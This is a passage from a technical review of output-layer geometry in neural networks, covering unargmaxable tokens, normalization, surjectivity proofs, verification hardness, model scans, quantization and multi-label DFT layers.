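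Without a shift or an output bias, the extra equation doesn't rule out any top predictions. Lengthening or shortening a feature vector multiplies all scores by the same positive number, so their order and signs stay the same. Every direction from the origin meets the ellipsoid, so every region does too. Llama 3 has neither a shift nor an output bias, so the result of the layer check still holds for models like it.

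A shift is harmless as long as the origin stays inside the ellipsoid, which happens when the squares of β_i/γ_i add up to less than d. Anyone with the weights can compute this sum. If the origin lies outside, some directions from it miss the ellipsoid, and the network cannot produce outputs that require those directions.

An output bias can rule out outputs even when the ellipsoid is centered on the origin. In the earlier four-class example, the fourth class has a bias of 1, and the third class wins only where a + b is greater than 3. RMS normalization gives a vector of two features a length of √2, so a + b is at most 2 and the third class can never win, although it passes the layer check in a large box. If a trained scale doubles both features, all four classes can win. If the scale is 4, the third class can win but the fourth cannot, because the fourth wins only inside a triangle around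 the origin whose farthest corner is 4.24 away, and every feature vector has length 5.66.

In practice, the normalization formula includes a constant ε to prevent division by zero, so very small vectors can end up inside the ellipsoid. With a typical ε of 10^−5, the fourth class could win in the last case only if the numbers entering the normalization were smaller than about 0.004. Such vectors seem to be rare. In the two models that Finlayson and colleagues examined, with 64 and 4,096 features, nearly all normalized vectors were close to full length, especially in the larger model.

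The layer check can account for normalization by replacing its box with the filled ellipsoid. The problem is still convex, though no longer linear, and standard software can solve it.

The other common method, layer normalization, subtracts the mean of the features before rescaling them. The features then add up to zero (before any scale or shift), which removes one dimension. With two features, the only possible vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In the three-class example, the third class always scores 0 while one of the others scores 1, so the network can never predict the third class.

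Losing one dimension out of 4,096 is minor, but losing one matters for a DFT layer with the minimum of 2k + 1 columns. Layer normalization directly before that layer, without a shift or an output bias, would leave 2k dimensions, which is too few for any narrow layer to produce every k-active set. A designer can avoid this by using RMS normalization or by normalizing earlier, before the linear map that produces the features. Any final normalization also fixes the norm of the feature vector. Cutoffs other than one half may need a larger norm, so the DFT guarantee no longer automatically extends to them.

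### Blocks that can produce any vector

Normalization passes on every direction only if the rest of the encoder can produce every direction. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a very common design can. Modern language models consist of a stack of blocks, and each block adds an update to its own input, an arrangement known as a residual connection. In the pre-norm version, the block normalizes a copy of the input before computing the update. Its output is

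g(x) = x + f(N(x))

where N is the normalization and f can be any continuous function, such as an attention layer or a small feedforward network.

The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If a continuous function sends every point of a ball to a point in the same ball, at least one point stays where it is. In one dimension, this means that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal. The argument has four steps:

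- Normalized vectors have limited length, so f(N(x)) is never longer than some number M, whatever x is.
- Pick any target y and define F(x) = y − f(N(x)). The length of F(x) is at most the length of y plus M.
- F therefore sends the ball whose radius is the length of y plus M + 1 into itself, and some point x* in it satisfies F(x*) = x*.
- Rearranging gives x* + f(N(x*)) = y, so the block outputs y when its input is x*.

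The same proof works for a whole sequence of vectors. It also extends to a stack of blocks, because the input required by the last block can serve as the target for the block before it. The encoder is then surjective up to its final normalization, meaning that every sequence of output vectors has a sequence of input vectors that produces it.

Jiang and Haghtalab leave ε out of their formula for simplicity, but their theorem requires a continuous function, and normalization without ε jumps at zero. With a single feature, normalization without ε turns every positive number into 1 and every negative number into −1. If f multiplies by 5, the block outputs x + 5 for positive x and x − 5 for negative x, so it never outputs anything between −5 and 5. Adding an ε of 10^−5 makes these outputs reachable, but all outputs between −4.9 and 4.9 then come from inputs within 0.015 of zero. So a block can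 be surjective even when many of its outputs require very precise inputs.

Even if the encoder is surjective, a token inside the convex hull can't be the top prediction, because no feature vector ranks it first. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore limit their claim about top predictions to tokens that some direction separates from all others. They argue that an input can bring the probability of such a token as close to 1 as desired by making the feature vector long enough. A final normalization bounds the vector's length, so the highest probability a token can reach depends on the trained weights.

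### Blocks that cannot

Other designs lack this property. Jiang and Haghtalab call a design almost always surjective if, for all weights except a set of zero volume, the network can produce all outputs except a set of zero volume. If the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the network can produce all outputs except such a set.

| Block | Almost always surjective? |
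|---|---|
| Feedforward network, pre-norm with residual connection | Yes |
| Attention, pre-norm with residual connection | Yes |
| Retention (a form of linear attention) alone | Yes |
| Attention alone | No |
| Two-layer feedforward network alone, with ReLU or GeLU | No |

The two-layer network can fail to reach some outputs because its hidden units have a lower limit. They use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or GeLU, a smooth variant that never falls below about −0.17. If all the weights from the hidden units to one output are positive, that output also has a lower limit. The set of such weights has positive volume, which is enough for a "no" in the table, but they are extremely unlikely in a large network. With 3,072 hidden units and random signs, the probability for a given output is 1 in 2^3072. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee but is little evidence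 about a typical trained network.

Attention computes each output as a weighted average over the current position and all earlier ones, with weights that come from exponentials. Suppose there is one feature, and the query, key and value weights are −1, 1 and 1. If the first output is 0, the first input must be 0. The second output then depends only on the second input a, and equals a/(e^(a²) + 1). As a grows, the denominator grows much faster than the numerator, so the second output stays between −0.28 and 0.28. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that the same thing happens in any number of dimensions for a set of weights with positive volume.

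Retention leaves out the exponentials and averaging used in softmax attention. With one feature and all weights equal to 1, its first output is the cube of the first input. Every real number has a real cube root, so the first output can take any real value. The general proof finds the inputs one position at a time.

Some networks normalize after adding the update instead of before, so their blocks can only output points on the ellipsoid. Jiang and Haghtalab show that one such block can reach the whole ellipsoid for almost all weights, if f is a GeLU network with no biases and layers of equal width. They leave open whether a stack of these blocks can also reach the whole ellipsoid.

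### Free input vectors and typed prompts

The main limit of these proofs is that they assume the input vectors can be chosen freely. A user who types a prompt can only choose tokens, and the model turns each token into a fixed vector, its embedding. There are finitely many prompts of a given length, and all of them could fall outside the set of inputs that produce a particular output. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems do not directly cover attacks through typed prompts.

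In a simplified form of text generation, where the model feeds its first output vector back in as the next input, no prompt can produce certain pairs of output vectors. Each block adds an update of limited length, so the whole stack can move a vector by at most some distance C. The second output vector must therefore lie within C of the first, whatever the prompt.

The same bound applies to typed prompts. Before the final normalization, the vector at the last position lies within C of the input vector for the last token. By itself, this bound excludes some directions if and only if C is smaller than the length of that input vector.

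To test the theory, Jiang and Haghtalab searched for input vectors that make GPT-2 output chosen sentences. Twenty of the sentences came from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, after GPT-2 was trained, and had 7 to 37 words. The other 25 each consisted of 2 to 50 random words. The search went through each sentence from left to right, and at each position it started from a vector of zeros and took 200 steps of gradient descent to bring the network's output close to the target. It succeeded for all 45 sentences and took about 10 seconds per token on an A100 graphics processor.

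The experiment shows that suitable input vectors exist and are easy to find, at least for these sentences. It does not cover GPT-2's whole vocabulary. The search could also choose any input vector at every position, which made each token a separate and fairly easy problem, but in ordinary generation the model has to continue from its own previous tokens.

A model's ability to reproduce a text therefore does not prove that the text was in its training data, particularly if the input was unusual. For the same reason, training alone cannot rule out harmful outputs if an attacker controls the input vectors.

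### Why checking a whole network is hard

Designing the encoder to be surjective guarantees by construction that it can reach every point in its output space. Without such a design, someone would have to check the network's trained weights, which is much harder than checking the last layer.

*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) studies nearly the simplest case, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output number. It shows that biases in the hidden layer do not affect whether the network is surjective, so we can ignore them. Without them, doubling the input doubles the output, and the network is surjective exactly when some input gives a positive output and another gives a negative one. Finding an input with a nonzero output is easy, but deciding whether the network can also produce an output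 of the opposite sign is NP-complete.

In their proof, Froese and colleagues turn a known hard graph problem into a network. The problem is to split the nodes of a graph into two groups so that the connections between the groups have a positive total weight. Individual weights can be negative. The network has one input x_i per node and computes the sum of w_ij |x_i − x_j| over all connections, where w_ij is the weight of the connection between nodes i and j. Two ReLU units are enough for each absolute value. If we set x_i to 1 for the nodes in one group and 0 for the others, only connections between the groups contribute, so the output is their total weight. Froese and colleagues show that if any input gives a positive output, one of these splits does too. A fast test for positive outputs would therefore solve the graph problem quickly.

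The same result applies to verification, which means checking whether a network's outputs stay within given limits for all inputs in some set. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer, one output and any input set that contains a small ball. (A problem is coNP-hard if answering "no" to it is as hard as answering "yes" to an NP-hard one.) So shrinking the input set doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty.

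By contrast, the last-layer check needs only one linear program per output, which takes polynomial time. Each hidden ReLU unit is either on or off, and the network is linear only while the pattern of on and off units stays the same. A whole-network check may therefore have to solve a separate linear program for each pattern.

Restricting the number of inputs d helps only to a limited extent. A network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer, and at most n units in each hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. For 10 inputs and 100 units per layer, this is about 10^20 pieces with one hidden layer and 10^60 with three. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that going through all the pieces is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis,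 a widely used assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time. Even with two inputs, deciding surjectivity is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow.

These results concern networks with a single output, and the 2024 paper leaves open how to characterize surjectivity for two or more. They are also worst-case results, so a particular trained network may be easier to check. If an input that leads to the output is already known, running the network once confirms that the output is reachable. Proving that no such input exists is hard in general, but if the last-layer check has already ruled the output out, no further proof is needed, whatever the encoder does.

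### What verification tools can handle

If an output passes the last-layer check, one could use a verification tool to try to prove that the network never produces it. Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds such a proof or returns an input that leads to the output. An annual competition compares neural network verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that 11 teams entered 13 tools and that the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems.

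The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of these problems, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it calculates limits on each unit's possible values and, if those limits are too loose, splits the problem into smaller cases.

Most of these problems are much narrower than the question of whether any input leads to a given output. A typical one is to determine whether small changes to the pixels of a single image can change the predicted class. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems involve changing only one pixel. The benchmark closest to the reachability question covers the entire range of states of simple control systems, but its networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

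The competition also has a benchmark with vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models. These transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while a language model with 7 billion parameters has about 100,000 times as many. To make verification easier, their designers replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which in a trained network only multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds another. These vision transformers therefore lack the step that restricts the features to an ellipsoid.

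Even modest networks can be difficult to check. In one set of tests, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on six image classifiers designed to be robust. It ran out of time on 5 percent of the problems overall, and on 14 percent for the hardest network.

Rounding causes the same problem here as in the last-layer check. In 2026 the organizers began to rerun every counterexample in fixed software, with no tolerance on the input. If the output met the required conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. A last-layer certificate provides a proof that others can check. The tools do not yet have to supply one, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

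No tool in the competition comes close to proving that a full-size language model can never produce a given token, whatever the prompt. For networks of that size, the practical options are to check the last layer and to search for inputs that produce the required outputs.

### Possible but hard to learn

An output can pass all these tests and still never appear, because training may not find the weights that produce it. Godey and Artzi's experiment with repeated symbols gave an early example. They argue that a narrow output layer makes learning harder by compressing the training signal.

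After each training example, the gradient of the loss shows how each score should change. For a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, this gradient has 100,352 numbers. To pass it back to the encoder, the network multiplies it by the transpose of W, which leaves only 4,096 numbers. This multiplication removes the part of the gradient that no change in the features could produce.

In the three-class example, each class has a probability of one third at the zero feature vector. If the third class is correct, a gradient step on the scores would lower the first two by one third each and raise the third by two thirds. No change in the features can do this, because the first two scores always add up to the third. The part of this change that the features can produce is 1/9, 1/9 and 2/9, which raises all three scores but the third one most.

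Godey and Artzi measure the length of the lost part as a share of the length of the whole gradient. This share is 94 percent in the example, and it was about 95 to 99 percent on ordinary web text in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. The surviving part in those models is therefore 14 to 31 percent as long as the whole gradient, not 1 to 5 percent, because the two parts are at right angles and the squares of their shares add up to 1. This agrees with the researchers' other measure, the cosine of the angle between the surviving part and the whole gradient, which was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

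A large loss is not harmful in itself. In the example, the features still move directly toward the third class. The encoder always receives the correct gradient for its features. The lost part represents a change that features alone cannot make.

Godey and Artzi argue that learning suffers because training has to correct many contexts and tokens at once. The scores form a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. To first order, one training step can change this table only by a matrix of rank at most 2d, while the ideal change has a rank close to the vocabulary size. Godey and Artzi also found that a relatively small number of well-chosen directions would capture 50 to 70 percent of the gradient, but trained output layers do not line up with those directions.

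To measure the effect on training, the researchers trained eight language models of about 2 billion parameters, each on 11 billion tokens of web text. The models had the same vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and the same encoder, with six layers and a width of 4,096, and differed only in the output layer. The researchers split this layer into two matrices. The first reduces the features to between 32 and 4,096 numbers, depending on the model, and the second computes the scores from those numbers.

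Wider output layers learned faster throughout. The model with 4,096 features reached the final loss of the model with 32 features after about 700 million tokens, a sixteenth as many as that model used. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 features still raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points.

The models' total size varied only from 1.8 to 2.0 billion parameters, which is unlikely to explain such gaps. But a layer with 32 features can represent fewer probability distributions, so part of the difference may come from this older limit rather than the compressed gradient. The experiment with repeated symbols avoids that problem, though its larger vocabularies had fewer examples of each symbol. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that narrow layers slow learning, but they don't show how much of the slowdown is due to the gradient.

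*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) offers further evidence. It adds a second output path that can copy a token from earlier in the text. The model predicts a position to copy from and mixes the result with the usual softmax probabilities. The training signal for this path does not pass through W alone, so it reaches the encoder less compressed. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models reached the final loss of ordinary models 1.25 times as fast with full attention, and twice as fast when attention covered only the last 256 tokens.

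Copying is also useful in itself, because about 60 percent of the tokens in the training data had appeared earlier in the same context. But predictions improved even for tokens the model did not copy, which fits the gradient-based explanation.

If a token inside the convex hull occurs earlier in the text, the copying path can also make it the most probable output, because the model can put most of its probability on copying it.

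## What scans of released models found

The geometry of a softmax layer allows unargmaxable tokens but does not guarantee them, so only checking real models can show how common they are.

### Early signs in small models

Demeter and colleagues used an approximate test to flag words inside the convex hull in two small language models, AWD-LSTM and Mixture of Softmaxes (MoS), which averages several softmax distributions. They trained each model with 50, 100 and 200 features on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They then took the 500 flagged words and the 500 unflagged words that reached the highest probabilities on the training text, and averaged the peak probabilities separately for each group.

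| Model | Features | Words flagged | Average peak, flagged words | Average peak, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 44.3% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 89.2% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 99.0% |
| MoS | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 76.5% |
| MoS | 100 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 92.9% |
| MoS | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 97.3% |

The effect weakened as the number of features grew, much more clearly in MoS than in AWD-LSTM. It also barely changed overall accuracy. When the researchers mixed in a model based on counts of three-word sequences, which has no hull, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 646 to 307 on the flagged words in the test text, but only from 67.4 to 67.0 over all words.

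The counts are weak evidence. On 10 features, the test had found only 68 percent of the interior words, and an exact comparison was too slow for larger layers. For each model, the researchers also chose the lowest value of the test's adjustable setting that flagged at least 1,000 words, so a count that high was guaranteed. The 40 percent average for MoS is suspicious too. A word inside the hull cannot have a probability above 50 percent, apart from the effect of a small bias, so some of the flagged words were probably not inside.

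### An exact scan of 150 models

Grivas and colleagues replaced the approximate test with the reflection search and linear program described earlier, and ran both on publicly available models.

| Models | Number scanned | Features | Models with unargmaxable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, GPT-2) | 7 | 768 or 1,024 | 0 |
| Translation, Helsinki | 32 | 512 | 13 |
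| Translation, Edinburgh | 82 | 500 or 512 | 0 |
| Translation, Bergamot | 25 | 256, 512 or 1,024 | 0 |
| Translation, Facebook (FAIR) | 4 | 1,024 | 0 |

All 13 affected models came from the Helsinki family. The Arabic–English model had the most unargmaxable tokens, 184, followed by Russian–English with 159. Spanish–Arabic had only one. These counts include only target-language tokens without digits or punctuation.

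The 13 counts add up to 584, counting a token once for each model it appears in. For distinct tokens, the paper gives two totals in the same sentence, 427 and 476, without explaining the difference. By either total, most are single characters (307). The rest include the marker for unknown words and odd strings of accented letters. The only two recognizable pieces of words are "erecti", in the Bulgarian–English model, and "Предварительны", most of the Russian word for "preliminary", in the English–Russian one.

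Both pieces come from quirks of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It normally splits these words in other ways and produces "erecti" mainly for misspellings and rare medical terms. A model that cannot output one of these pieces can therefore still write the word with other tokens.

Some of the 584 tokens may not be strictly unargmaxable. In the Arabic–English model, the reflection search failed on only 40 tokens, yet the paper lists 184 as unargmaxable. The Russian–English model had 90 failures but 159 listed tokens, and the French–Russian model had 34 failures but 43 listed tokens. Most likely, the search found winning feature vectors for the extra tokens, at least 222 in all, but only outside the box from −100 to 100, and the linear program then found none inside it. If so, calling these tokens unargmaxable assumes that features never leave the box. The researchers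 measured the features of two other models, but not of these three.

### Why rare tokens lose

The unargmaxable tokens were mostly rare, and the search also needed more steps for rare tokens that were argmaxable. Softmax training helps explain this. Each training example pulls the correct token's row toward the current feature vector and pushes each other token's row away from it, in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. Rare tokens are seldom correct, so their rows are almost always pushed, and in nearly the same way, which moves them in the same direction and leaves them close together. Rare tokens also tend to have short rows, which are more likely to lie inside the hull.

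The number of features alone does not explain the Helsinki results. With 10,000 classes and random weights, Grivas and colleagues expect no unargmaxable classes beyond about 30 features, and the Helsinki models have 512. Training must have moved the affected classes' weight rows into the hull. It is unclear why this happened in only one family, because the models differ in many ways. Like the Helsinki models, the Bergamot models have a bias and share their weights between input and output, but none was affected.

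Narrower layers were sometimes easier to verify. The Bergamot project provides large "teacher" models and small "students" trained on a teacher's translations (distillation). Students have 256 or 512 features and teachers have 1,024, yet the search needed only about one step per token for the students and many more for the teachers. This reverses the pattern for random weights, where the search gets easier as features are added. Grivas and colleagues remark that training on the original data can lead to awkward arrangements of rows. A teacher's translations usually vary less than human ones, so students may have fewer such arrangements, but the scan did not test this explanation.

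The number of tokens on which the search fails can also depend on the random seed used to set a model's starting weights. Three of the Edinburgh models for Chinese–English translation differ only in this seed, and the search failed on 8 tokens in the first, 3 in the second and 366 in the third. The linear program then showed that all of these tokens were argmaxable.

### How far the reassurance goes

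Grivas and colleagues concluded that most practitioners need not worry about unargmaxable tokens. The evidence supports this for the models they scanned, since those tokens were rare and had substitutes. Their result concerns greedy decoding, but translation systems usually use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and can choose a token that ranks second. Beam search should therefore make an unargmaxable token less harmful, but the researchers left that question open.

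The scan also does not establish a rate for models in general. Thirteen of the 150 models (about 9 percent) had unargmaxable tokens, but the rate was 41 percent in the Helsinki family and zero in the other 118 models, so the overall figure depends heavily on which models were selected. Grivas warns in the thesis that future language models could have unargmaxable tokens, as could the scanned models after fine-tuning (further training on new data).

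### Newer language models

*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports using the same code to check two more transformer language models and again finding no unargmaxable words.

*Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (Pappalardo, 2026) found 2,233 unargmaxable tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a widely used language model. That is about 1.5 percent of its vocabulary. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-70B have none among about 128,000 tokens. The study is mainly about rounding the weights (quantization), but these results are for the original weights.

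Pappalardo's method differs from the 2022 one. It first looks for a feature vector that makes the token win. If it finds none, it calculates an upper limit on the token's margin, which here means the largest lead over the runner-up that any feature vector of length 1 can give. Finally, it looks for another row with identical weights. Finding one proves that the token can't win outright, because the two tokens always have equal scores. A small margin without an identical row only makes a token suspect. Of the 2,233 tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2,212 are exact duplicates. A decoder that settles ties by position could still output one token from each group of duplicates, but the input would not affect which one.

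The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B is harder to classify. About 1,400 of its rows form a cluster in which nearest neighbors are only 0.00001 to 0.0001 apart. If a token in this cluster can get the highest score at all, it can do so only by a tiny margin, so a small rounding error can change the answer.

Some of the Qwen tokens are common words. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) scores tokens from the weights alone and lists about 6,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B as apparently unused. Many of these share virtually the same minimum score, as duplicate rows would, including the Thai words for "that", "have" and "all". The model may still be able to write such words using shorter tokens. But although "noise" was a fair description of the unargmaxable tokens in the translation models, it may not fit those in a multilingual vocabulary.

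These findings are compatible with the more favorable result of Basri and Jacobs. A layer can give accurate probabilities to many groups of leading tokens and still contain two identical rows, whose tokens always receive equal probabilities.

### What rounding adds

Quantization can create duplicate rows. If the available values are 0.1 apart, the weights 0.42 and 0.44 both become 0.4. Two rows whose weights all round to the same values become identical, so neither token can score higher than every other token.

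Pappalardo tested this with simple rounding of the output layer and other weights. At 8 bits per weight, a common setting, the number of additional unargmaxable tokens depended on the rounding scheme:

| Model | Before rounding | Added at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 160–284 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 221–287 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | about 1,400 in the cluster | 830–834 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,233 | 0 |

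The loss is mostly harmless for Llama. In the 70B model, 254 of the 287 lost tokens are reserved special tokens. GPT-2 lost no tokens until Pappalardo reduced its weights to 3 bits. With one 3-bit scheme, it lost 175 tokens, 70 of them numeric, including single digits and years.

The tokens that Qwen2.5-0.5B lost were mainly Thai. One 8-bit version of its output layer cannot output 550 of 2,550 Thai tokens, compared with 12 of 94,739 tokens in Latin script. The median length of a Thai row is 0.30, the same as for rows in the cluster, while the median for the whole vocabulary is 0.46. Rounding therefore merges many Thai rows with the cluster. The model's score on a Thai reading test did not fall, but it was close to guessing before and after rounding, and a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of the ability to write Thai.

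How many unargmaxable tokens quantization adds to the models people run depends on the software. One popular method, AWQ, leaves the output layer at 16 bits and adds none. Another, GPTQ, rounds the layer to 8 bits by default in the version Pappalardo used. This rounding added 180 unargmaxable tokens in Qwen2.5-0.5B but none in Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen2.5-1.5B. Even converting the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to a different 16-bit format added 75. A scan that finds no unargmaxable tokens in the published weights therefore doesn't rule them out in a converted copy, and anyone who needs the result has to scan the file they run.

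### Tokens that are possible but almost never appear

Far more often, a token is missing because the model hardly saw it in training. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, often from different data, so its vocabulary can include strings that are rare or absent in the model's training text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which made some models respond erratically. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched more than 20 open models for such tokens, which they call under-trained.

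They first ranked the tokens by signs in the weights that they had received too little training. One sign is an output row that points in nearly the same direction as the rows of tokens known to be unused. Another, for models with separate input and output weights, is an input row with a very small norm. They then tested the most suspicious 2 percent with repetitive prompts that make the model very likely to output an ordinary token. If a token's probability stayed below 1 percent for every prompt, they counted it as confirmed to be undertrained.

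| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 |

Every model scanned had some useless tokens, typically between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX has fewer than OLMo, although the two use nearly the same tokenizer. GPT-NeoX's developers built the tokenizer from the same data they used to train the model, which probably explains much of the difference. A single document can create a useless token. In the code model StarCoder2, several long tokens come from one file that repeats a string of dummy Latin to demonstrate long variable names in Java.

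Most under-trained tokens are probably argmaxable. Land and Bartolo confirmed 462 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 70B, while Pappalardo found no unargmaxable tokens in Llama-3.1-70B, a later version with the same vocabulary. Some feature vectors would give these tokens the highest score, but the encoder was rarely or never trained to produce them. It learned instead to give the whole group very low scores. To output one of these tokens, it would have to raise the group's scores and use small differences between similar rows to select the right one.

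A certificate that a token is unargmaxable is stronger evidence than the prompt results, because it covers every possible input and the prompts cover only those that somebody tried. A low probability can also have another cause. In the model Jamba, the marker that opens a text reached a probability of only about 10^−8, although it clearly occurred in training, because the model receives it only as input and never has to predict it. Testing only the top 2 percent also misses some cases. When Land and Bartolo tested nearly the whole OLMo vocabulary, they confirmed 191 tokens instead of 175.

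More training can make a neglected token usable. Gemma 3's vocabulary includes 99 tokens that its developers deliberately left unused. In *To See the Unseen* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the 1B model on logic problems that used these tokens as symbols. The model needed about 5,000 steps to reach roughly 90 percent accuracy, compared with fewer than 500 when the symbols were letters or ordinary adjectives. Training can also separate identical output rows, because the two rows stop receiving the same update once one of their tokens is the correct answer.

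## Training experiments in multi-label classification

Each released model has an output layer of one fixed width, so scanning these models cannot isolate the effect of width on label sets. Grivas and colleagues therefore trained their own models on three tasks. For each task, they kept the encoder fixed, varied the number of features, and compared ordinary sigmoid layers with DFT layers.

### Three tasks and two output layers

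| | MIMIC-III | BioASQ | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Clinical notes | Biomedical abstracts | Photographs |
| Labels (n) | 8,921 | 20,000 | 8,933 |
| Most labels per example (k) | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Encoder | Convolutional network | PubMedBERT | TResNet |
| Numbers the encoder produces | 500 | 768 | 2,432 |
| Training examples | 47,723 | about 100,000 | 108,228 |
| Test examples checked | 3,371 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

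Grivas and colleagues trained the convolutional network from scratch. It reads a note through short windows of neighboring words. They also further trained two networks that others had pretrained. PubMedBERT is a language model pretrained on biomedical abstracts, and TResNet is an image network pretrained to label OpenImages.

In each model, a linear map turns the encoder's output into the features for the output layer. The ordinary layer has d features and d trainable columns, with d between 25 and 400 (500 for MIMIC-III). The DFT layer has the same d trainable columns plus 2k + 1 fixed ones (161 for MIMIC-III and 101 for the other two tasks). Neither layer has a bias.

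The researchers trained each version three times with different random seeds. They stopped a run once its validation result had not improved for 10 evaluations. For BioASQ, they made sure every heading occurred in both the training and the test data, so that they would not attribute a failure to predict a heading to the output layer when the model had never seen that heading.

After training, they ran the linear program on the correct label set of every test example to check whether the output layer could produce that set. The check doesn't show whether the network predicted it.

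### Which correct answers the layers could produce

The table gives the median number of test label sets over the three runs. "Radius 1" counts only sets whose region contains a ball of radius 1 or more, in the box that extends to 10,000.

| Task | d | Ordinary, argmaxable | Ordinary, radius 1 | DFT, argmaxable | DFT, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (3,371) | 25 | 229 | 229 | 3,371 | 3,216 |
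| | 50 | 1,515 | 1,515 | 3,371 | 3,356 |
| | 100 | 3,137 | 3,137 | 3,371 | 3,370 |
| | 200 | 3,370 | 3,370 | 3,371 | 3,371 |
| | 500 | 3,371 | 3,371 | 3,371 | 3,371 |
| BioASQ (10,000) | 25 | 880 | 879 | 9,995 | 8,174 |
| | 50 | 6,498 | 6,483 | 10,000 | 9,925 |
| | 100 | 9,951 | 9,950 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| | 200, 400 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| OpenImages (10,000) | 25 | 2,758 | 2,757 | 10,000 | 9,981 |
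| | 50 | 8,439 | 8,435 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| | 100 | 9,997 | 9,997 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| | 200, 400 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The ordinary clinical model could output the correct codes for 7 percent of the test records with 25 features, 45 percent with 50, and 93 percent with 100. Most of the label sets it could not produce had many labels. Grivas explains that the more labels a set has, the less likely the training data is to contain large parts of the same combination.

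The proof guarantees the five BioASQ sets missing from the DFT column, but the solver could not confirm them, probably because their regions are too thin. The solver did confirm 1,821 other BioASQ sets for the DFT layer with 25 trainable columns, but their regions had a radius below 1. Grivas found that the label sets most models predicted had regions with a radius above 100, so a network is unlikely ever to output a set whose region is that much smaller. Even without those 1,821 sets, the DFT layer did far better than an ordinary layer with the same number of trainable columns.

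### What the accuracy scores measure

Grivas and colleagues also compared how well the networks predicted labels. Their main measure was F1@8 for MIMIC-III and F1@10 for the other tasks. F1@8 is based on the eight labels with the highest predicted probabilities. Precision is the share of those eight that are correct, and recall is the share of the example's correct labels that are among the eight. F1@8 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high.

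In the researchers' plots, the DFT layer scored higher than the other layer with up to 200 trainable columns, and the margin was wide when there were few columns. With more columns, the two layers scored about the same on MIMIC-III. The researchers also improved on the clinical precision that Mullenbach and colleagues had reported for the same kind of encoder, but they credit part of that gain to a different learning rate and to the linear map after the encoder.

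These F1@8 scores do not show whether the extra argmaxable label sets helped. F1@8 depends only on which eight labels rank highest, while a label set is argmaxable only if some feature vector gives every label's score the right sign. In the earlier example with the rows (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), no feature vector produces the set −−+. But the feature vector (1,1) ranks the third label highest, so a measure based only on the top label would count the prediction as correct.

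None of the researchers' measures counts how often a network predicts the whole label set correctly. The experiment therefore shows that the DFT layer made many more correct answers possible and that networks with the layer often ranked labels better, but it does not show whether the two results are linked.

The claim of "up to 50% fewer" trainable parameters comes from comparing layers with similar scores. On BioASQ, a DFT layer with 100 trainable columns had a higher F1@10 than an ordinary layer with 200. Including the linear map, the DFT version has about 2.15 million trainable parameters, 48 percent fewer than the ordinary version's roughly 4.15 million. These counts leave out the encoder, PubMedBERT, which has roughly 110 million parameters, so the whole network shrinks by less than 2 percent. The reduction would matter more with millions of labels, where the output layer can be much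 larger than the encoder.

### A comparison at equal total width

In each row of the table, the two layers have the same number of trainable columns, but the DFT layer receives more features. With 25 trainable columns on MIMIC-III, the DFT layer receives 186 features and the ordinary layer receives 25. Most of the difference in argmaxable sets disappears when the layers are compared by total width.

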